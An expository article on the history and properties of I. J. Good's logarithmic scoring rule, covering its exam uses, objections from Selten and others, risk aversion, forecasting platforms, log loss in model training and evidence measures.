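Quasi-utilities stand in for utilities when people can't specify Marschak's payoffs. Good and the physician W. I. Card addressed such a case in a 1971 paper on medical diagnosis. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* reports that they wanted to maximise the expected utility of the diagnostic process, including the patient's condition and the costs. The substitutes they proposed included expected weight of evidence and the average information that a test transfers.

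Two imaginary tests for a disease show what a doctor gives up by using a substitute. Half of all patients have the disease. Test A is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient has it. Test B never gives a false alarm but misses half the cases, so it is right 75% of the time. A transfers 0.278 bits on average and B transfers 0.311, because a positive result from B is always correct. A doctor who maximises information would choose B, but she should choose A if missing the disease is much worse than treating a healthy person.

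In 1979 Good published a two-page note, "Proper fees in multiple-choice examinations", on exams in which a candidate divides her probability among all the answers instead of ticking one. Savage had ended his own paper with hopes for this use, and Shuford and his colleagues had written about it in the 1960s. With five answers, b set at 5 and logarithms to base 2, a candidate who spreads her probability evenly gets 0, and one who is certain and right gets 2.32. A candidate who narrows the question down to two answers and gives each 0.5 gets 1.32 if either is correct. Under ordinary marking she would have to guess between them, and would get the same mark as an expert if she guessed right, or as someone who knew nothing if she guessed wrong.

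### "Their history ignored"

Later writers assigned credit differently. McCarthy did not mention Good in his letter, though he was writing from memory and mostly about contracts. Savage called Brier's article the earliest known reference to proper scoring rules, which is fair for proper rules in general. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to page 112 of "Rational Decisions", and believe that Winkler and Allan Murphy coined the term "proper" in 1968. McCutcheon cites Good's paper for the logarithmic rule.

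Good had noticed the problem by 1974. His subject index has an entry for logarithmic fees, under "Fees, fair", that reads "their history ignored", and another under his own name for "noncitations of". Both refer to item 844, which Virginia Tech identifies as his review of *Theories of Probability* (1973) by the American engineer Terrence Fine. He was evidently complaining that Fine had discussed logarithmic fees without saying where they came from or citing him.

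## Objections to the logarithmic score and its uses since 1980

Good's fee has no lower limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh a long run of good forecasts. Suppose 99 of 100 events occur. One forecaster gives every event a probability of 0.9999, and another gives every event 0.95. The table shows their average Brier scores and average *log loss*, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, calculated here with natural logarithms. Lower is better for both measures.

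| Forecast | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.9999 | 0.092 | 0.0100 |
| Always 0.95 | 0.081 | 0.0115 |

The two rules rank the forecasters in opposite orders. Under the logarithmic rule, the bold forecaster loses 9.21 on the one event that didn't occur and only 0.01 on the other 99 combined. Her probability was closer to the actual frequency of 0.99, missing it by 0.0099 while the cautious forecaster's missed it by 0.04, but her odds were much further off. She gave 9,999 to 1 on when the actual frequency corresponds to 99 to 1, so her odds were too high by a factor of 101, while his 19 to 1 was too low by a factor of 5.

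Which ranking is better depends on how people use the forecasts. Suppose that each event is a machine part lasting the day, so that the bold forecaster puts the chance of failure at 0.0001 and the cautious one at 0.05. A factory can replace a part in advance, at a cost of c for every £1 of damage that a failure would do, and should do so if the probability of failure is above c. If it replaces a sound part, it wastes c. If it keeps a part that fails, its avoidable loss is 1 − c. When factories act on a forecast of x for failure, and their values of c are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average avoidable loss is (1 − x)²/2 if the part fails and x²/2 if it doesn't, which is half the Brier score. If each factory has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) instead, the weighted losses are −ln x and −ln(1 − x), which is the log loss.

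The log loss therefore gives extra weight to factories where the precaution costs very little or nearly as much as the damage. In the example, the forecasts lead to different actions only when c is between 0.0001 and 0.05. Within that range, factories do better with the cautious forecaster if c is below 0.01 and with the bold one if it is above. The bold forecaster gets the better Brier score because the range above 0.01 is four times as wide. The log loss suits someone deciding on cheap precautions against disasters, while the Brier score suits someone who expects to face costs of all sizes equally often.

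### Zeros and very small probabilities

A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens has an infinite log loss. Shuford and his colleagues, who proved the locality theorem, thought this made the rule impossible to use in practice, since nobody can give a student a mark of minus infinity. The German economist Reinhard Selten complained in 1998 that the rule makes a wrong zero "an unforgivable sin". McCutcheon thinks the severity is fair, because someone who really believed in the zero would accept any number of bets against the event. He adds that the loss grows slowly as the probability shrinks towards zero. If a forecaster gives an outcome a probability of one in a trillion and it happens, her loss is only about 40 bits.

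Teachers have used the rule to grade exams. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, described multiple-choice exams in which students gave a probability to each answer. A student who gave zero to a correct answer had to drop the course or fail it. To avoid doing this by accident, students could choose a "safe harbor", which replaced any zero with a small number such as 0.001 and rescaled the other probabilities so that the total remained 1. Because the rescaled answers are still probabilities, students still do best by answering honestly.

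Limiting the penalty itself is less satisfactory. In a 1971 experiment, Winkler treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when calculating the penalty. Under this limit, a forecaster who believes an event's probability is below about 0.0027 does better to report zero, because she gains a little whenever the event doesn't occur and her loss is capped when it does.

Selten also objected that people can seldom tell whether a tiny probability should be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰, yet the difference could decide a comparison between two theories. McCutcheon answers that the difference matters little on average. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, stating 10⁻¹⁰ lowers the expected score by about 0.00015 bits per forecast. That is right about the long run, but Selten was worried about particular data sets. If the unlikely outcome occurs, the theory that gave it 10⁻⁵ gains a factor of 100,000 on the other, or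 50 decibans, which could outweigh all the other evidence.

### Does a forecast closer to the truth always score better?

Friedman (1983), in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, called a rule *effective* if, for some measure of distance between probability distributions, the expected score always falls as the forecast moves further from the truth. He proved that the quadratic rule and the spherical rule (the pseudospherical fee with a = 2) are both effective.

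The logarithmic rule fails this test under the usual distances. If the true probability is 0.9, a forecast of 0.98 is closer than one of 0.80, but it adds 0.084 to the expected log loss, compared with only 0.037 for the forecast of 0.80. This could matter when a forecaster can't state her exact beliefs and has to choose from a limited menu, such as the bell curves.

Nau (1985), in *Should Scoring Rules be "Effective"?*, replied that what effectiveness adds to strict properness is a kind of transitivity, which is hard to justify, and that it does not add the monotonicity its supporters wanted. An invented example shows what a distance requires. Three forecasters have these beliefs about three outcomes:

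- Ann: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1
- Ben: 0.3, 0.1, 0.6
- Cat: 0.1, 0.6, 0.3

If Ann has to state someone else's beliefs, she expects to lose 0.566 by stating Ben's and 0.757 by stating Cat's. Ben expects to lose the same two amounts by stating Cat's and Ann's beliefs, respectively, and Cat by stating Ann's and Ben's. If a smaller expected loss always meant a smaller distance between beliefs, Ann would be closer to Ben than to Cat, Ben closer to Cat than to Ann, and Cat closer to Ann than to Ben. That is impossible, so the logarithmic rule is not effective for any distance. But the cycle combines the preferences of three people with different beliefs, and none of them has inconsistent preferences.

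Nau's reply seems convincing, because the logarithmic rule already has a weaker kind of monotonicity. Machete (2012) proved in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that, for two outcomes, the smaller of two errors in the same direction always has the better expected score.

### Should errors count equally in both directions?

Machete also compared pairs of forecasts that err by the same amount in opposite directions. The logarithmic rule gives the better expected score to the less confident forecast, the spherical rule gives it to the more confident one, and Brier's rule gives both the same expected score.

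Savage had shown in 1971 that, with two outcomes, only the quadratic rule gives a symmetric loss, so that stating q when the truth is p loses as much as stating p when the truth is q. Selten made this a requirement for any number of outcomes, called it *neutrality*, and proved that only the quadratic rule meets it. He argued that fairness requires this, because if one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, each should count as equally far from the truth when the other is right.

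But evidence doesn't count equally against all theories. Suppose one theory gives a part no chance of failing, and another gives it a 50% chance of failing each day. If the second theory is right, a single failure refutes the first. If the first is right, each day without a failure only halves the odds of the second, which is never completely refuted.

McCutcheon's own reply avoids zero probabilities. One forecaster gives 1/2 to an event whose true probability is 1/4, and another gives 1/4 to an independent event whose true probability is 1/2. Their quadratic losses are equal. If each also forecasts the other's event correctly, and they are scored on the four possible combinations of outcomes, their quadratic losses become unequal, at 0.0625 for the first forecaster and 0.078 for the second, although neither has made a new mistake. Their expected logarithmic losses stay at 0.189 and 0.208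 bits. So the quadratic score is symmetric for single events, but it changes when forecasters add correct information.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

Forecasters paid in money do best to report their true probabilities only if they value every extra pound equally. Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970 that, under the quadratic rule, people who dislike risk do better to move their answers towards equal probabilities, and people who like risk towards 0 or 1. In a case they worked out in 1971, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.9 did best to report about 0.64.

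Winkler's remedy, already proposed in 1969, was to choose payments whose utility follows the scoring rule. The forecaster described earlier exaggerated because she was paid, in pounds, the probability she gave to what happened. If that payment were all the money she had, and its utility to her were its logarithm, her expected utility from saying x would be 0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln(1 − x). This is highest when x is 0.7, her actual probability, so the naive payment would be strictly proper for her.

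An employer seldom knows a forecaster's utilities, but can avoid the problem by paying her in lottery tickets for a single prize. She either wins or doesn't, so her expected utility rises in proportion to her chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. But a chance can't fall below zero, and the logarithmic fee has no lower bound, so lottery tickets suit a bounded score such as Brier's and can't reproduce the full logarithmic fee.

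Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, asked how much risk aversion matters. He assumed an exponential utility function, −e^(−m/R), where m is the payment and R is the forecaster's *risk tolerance*. Someone with a risk tolerance of £1,000 would just about accept an even chance of winning £1,000 or losing £500. For the logarithmic rule with two outcomes, his equations reduce to

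stated odds = (believed odds)^(1/(1 + k/R))

where k is the payment per unit of natural logarithm. At £100 per base-2 unit, k is £144. An adviser who believes 0.8 and has a risk tolerance of £1,000 should say 0.77. If his risk tolerance were only £100, he should say 0.64.

To compare the three rules, Bickel scaled them so that each paid the same amount for a correct forecast made with certainty and nothing for a forecast of equal probabilities. Over a wide range of stakes, the largest adjustment a forecaster might make was smallest under the logarithmic rule and largest under the spherical one. This is surprising because the logarithmic rule's penalty is unlimited, but the adjustment depends on the gap between the payments for being right and being wrong. With two outcomes, that gap is smaller under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic one until the stated probability reaches about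 0.904.

Bickel acknowledged that the order can change if the rules are scaled differently, and Machete objected that utility need not be exponential. The finding that small stakes remove most of the problem is probably more useful. For someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000, a k below $1,400 keeps the adjustment under 0.03 when there are two outcomes.

### Five years of Stanford exams

Bickel also had the answers of 1,030 Stanford students, who took a 15-question exam over five years. Each question had four possible answers, and the instructors used the logarithmic rule. He rescored the exams under the other two rules and measured how closely the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning that they were identical:

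| Rules compared | Single questions | Whole exam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic and logarithmic | 0.906 to 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Spherical and logarithmic | 0.974 to 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Spherical and quadratic | 0.948 to 1.000 | 0.997 |

Despite these high correlations, some students' ranks would have changed a lot. On one question, a tenth of the students would have fallen in rank by at least 21% of the class under the quadratic rule. A student who gave 0.6 to the correct answer could have scored anywhere from 0.57 to 0.72 out of 1, depending on how she divided the remaining 0.4 among the other answers. A student who gave the correct answer only 0.51 could also have scored 0.57.

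Bickel concluded that the logarithmic rule is best when ranks matter. His data alone can't establish that, because he counted it as a fault when a rule gave a lower score to a student who had put a higher probability on the correct answer, and a local rule never does this. The data do show that accepting locality makes little difference for a whole exam but sometimes a large one for a single question.

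### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts future events, bases all its scores on the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, its baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ x), where x is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This is Good's fee with b = 2, with each unit worth 100 points. The site's peer score compares a forecaster's logarithmic score with those of the others on the same question, so it measures the average weight of evidence for her forecasts against theirs.

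This is Good's original use, with points in place of a fee, and it continues the practice of scoring people that his paper began. Machete writes that Mark Roulston and Leonard Smith introduced the rule to meteorologists later, in 2002, under the name "Ignorance", and he credits the rule itself to Good's 1952 paper.

Rankings and prizes bring back the problem of incentives, because a forecaster who wants to come first doesn't simply maximise her expected score. Casey Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that two forecasters competing under the quadratic rule should exaggerate. Bickel reported in 2010 that nobody had yet compared how sensitive the different rules are to this effect of competition.

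### Log loss in statistical models

People who train statistical models reached the same formula by another route. Suppose that it rained on 7 days out of 10, and that a model has to give the same probability x every day. Its average log loss is

−0.7 ln x − 0.3 ln(1 − x)

This is lowest at x = 0.7. The calculation is the same as for the adviser, with the observed frequency in place of his belief. Minimising the sum of the log losses is the same as maximising the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the observed outcomes. This is the method of *maximum likelihood*, which Fisher developed in the 1910s and 1920s, long before Good's lecture.

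The two traditions now overlap. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, notes that the log loss of machine learning is the logarithmic scoring rule. In a 2004 technical report, Gneiting and Raftery recommended strictly proper rules both for keeping forecasters honest and for fitting models. Researchers also use log loss to test fitted models on new data, where it exposes overconfidence.

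Log loss is also convenient for long sequences. McCutcheon's example is a knockout tournament with 64 players, which has 2⁶³ possible sets of results. A forecaster can give a probability for each match as it comes up, and the 63 log losses add up to the log loss for the whole tournament. Similarly, when a model predicts a text one word at a time, its log losses on the words add up to its log loss on the whole text.

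Unlike logarithmic scores, Brier scores for independent events don't add up to the score for the events taken together. Suppose that it rains in both New York and Tokyo. One forecaster gave each city a probability of 1/2, and another gave New York 1/3 and Tokyo 4/5, both treating the cities as independent. If the cities are scored separately, the second forecaster has the better total (0.484 against 0.5, where lower is better). If the four combinations are scored together, the first does better (0.75 against 0.844). Under log loss, the second forecaster does better either way.

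### Philosophers' measures of accuracy

Philosophers use scoring rules to measure how accurate someone's beliefs are, without paying anyone. One aim is to show that beliefs ought to obey the laws of probability. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, describes a theorem, published by Joel Predd and colleagues in 2009, about rules that are strictly proper and continuous and that add up a score for every proposition. Under any such rule, if someone's beliefs break the laws of probability, there are other beliefs that obey them and score better whatever happens.

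Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would score better in both cases, at 0.32 and 0.72. They also do better under the logarithmic rule if it scores both propositions, but not under its local form, which counts only the probability given to what happened. Under the local form, someone who gave a probability of 1 to both rain and no rain would have no loss. McCutcheon avoids this by leaving the score undefined for beliefs that break the laws of probability.

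The Brier score is the more popular measure among philosophers, but it can worsen even when someone learns something true and gives more probability to the right answer. Suppose a detective gives three suspects probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and the first is guilty. She then learns that the third is innocent, and her probabilities become 0.18, 0.82 and 0. Her log loss improves, but her Brier score worsens from 1.215 to 1.339. McCutcheon cites Don Fallis and Peter Lewis (2015) for this conflict between the Brier score and ordinary Bayesian updating.

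Philosophers who defend the logarithmic rule, including McCutcheon, cite Good's paper for the formula. The argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability has a separate origin, since it requires only a suitable proper scoring rule and doesn't involve paying anyone a fee.

### Evidence that averages one

Turing found that the expected Bayes factor against a true hypothesis is exactly one. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, proved that, among strictly proper rules, only log loss has this property. They turn any scoring rule into a measure of evidence by taking

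evidence for the rival = e^(loss of the true hypothesis − loss of the rival)

for each observation, and multiplying the results. With log loss, the result is the Bayes factor.

A short argument covers the case of two outcomes. For a forecast of x, let A(x) be e^(−loss) if the event occurs and B(x) be e^(−loss) if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the rival's is x, the expected evidence is one when

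pA(x)/A(p) + (1 − p)B(x)/B(p) = 1

For a fixed p, this means that the points (A(x), B(x)) all lie on one straight line. The points don't depend on p, so neither does the line, and the coefficients p/A(p) and (1 − p)/B(p) must be constants. Then A(p) is proportional to p and B(p) to 1 − p, so the losses are −ln p and −ln(1 − p), apart from constants that cancel when two hypotheses are compared. Unlike the locality theorem, this result gives a reason to score Good's adviser logarithmically, but only if the firm wants to treat differences in score as evidence.

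The result assumes that evidence is the exponential of a difference in losses, that the losses are on the natural-logarithm scale, and that the average is one for every pair of hypotheses. The scale matters because doubling a loss leaves the rule strictly proper but can raise the average above one. This contradicts Polson and colleagues' further claim that every other strictly proper rule gives an average below one. Their example is a Brier score that gives 0.995 when the true probability is 1/2 and the rival's is 3/4. In the same case, doubling that Brier score raises the average to 1.20, and doubling the log loss raises it to 1.25.

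The paper identifies the difference in log losses as Good's weight of evidence, so this use comes more from his work with Turing's ideas than from the fee. It is useful in experiments where researchers check the results as they arrive. If the expected evidence against a true hypothesis starts at one and never rises, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often they look. Polson and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments of up to 500 tosses of a fair coin, testing the coin after every toss against a rival hypothesis of 0.65. The Bayes factor reached 20 in 4.2% of them. When they replaced 0.65 with whatever probability best fitted the tosses so far, the figure rose to 22.5%.
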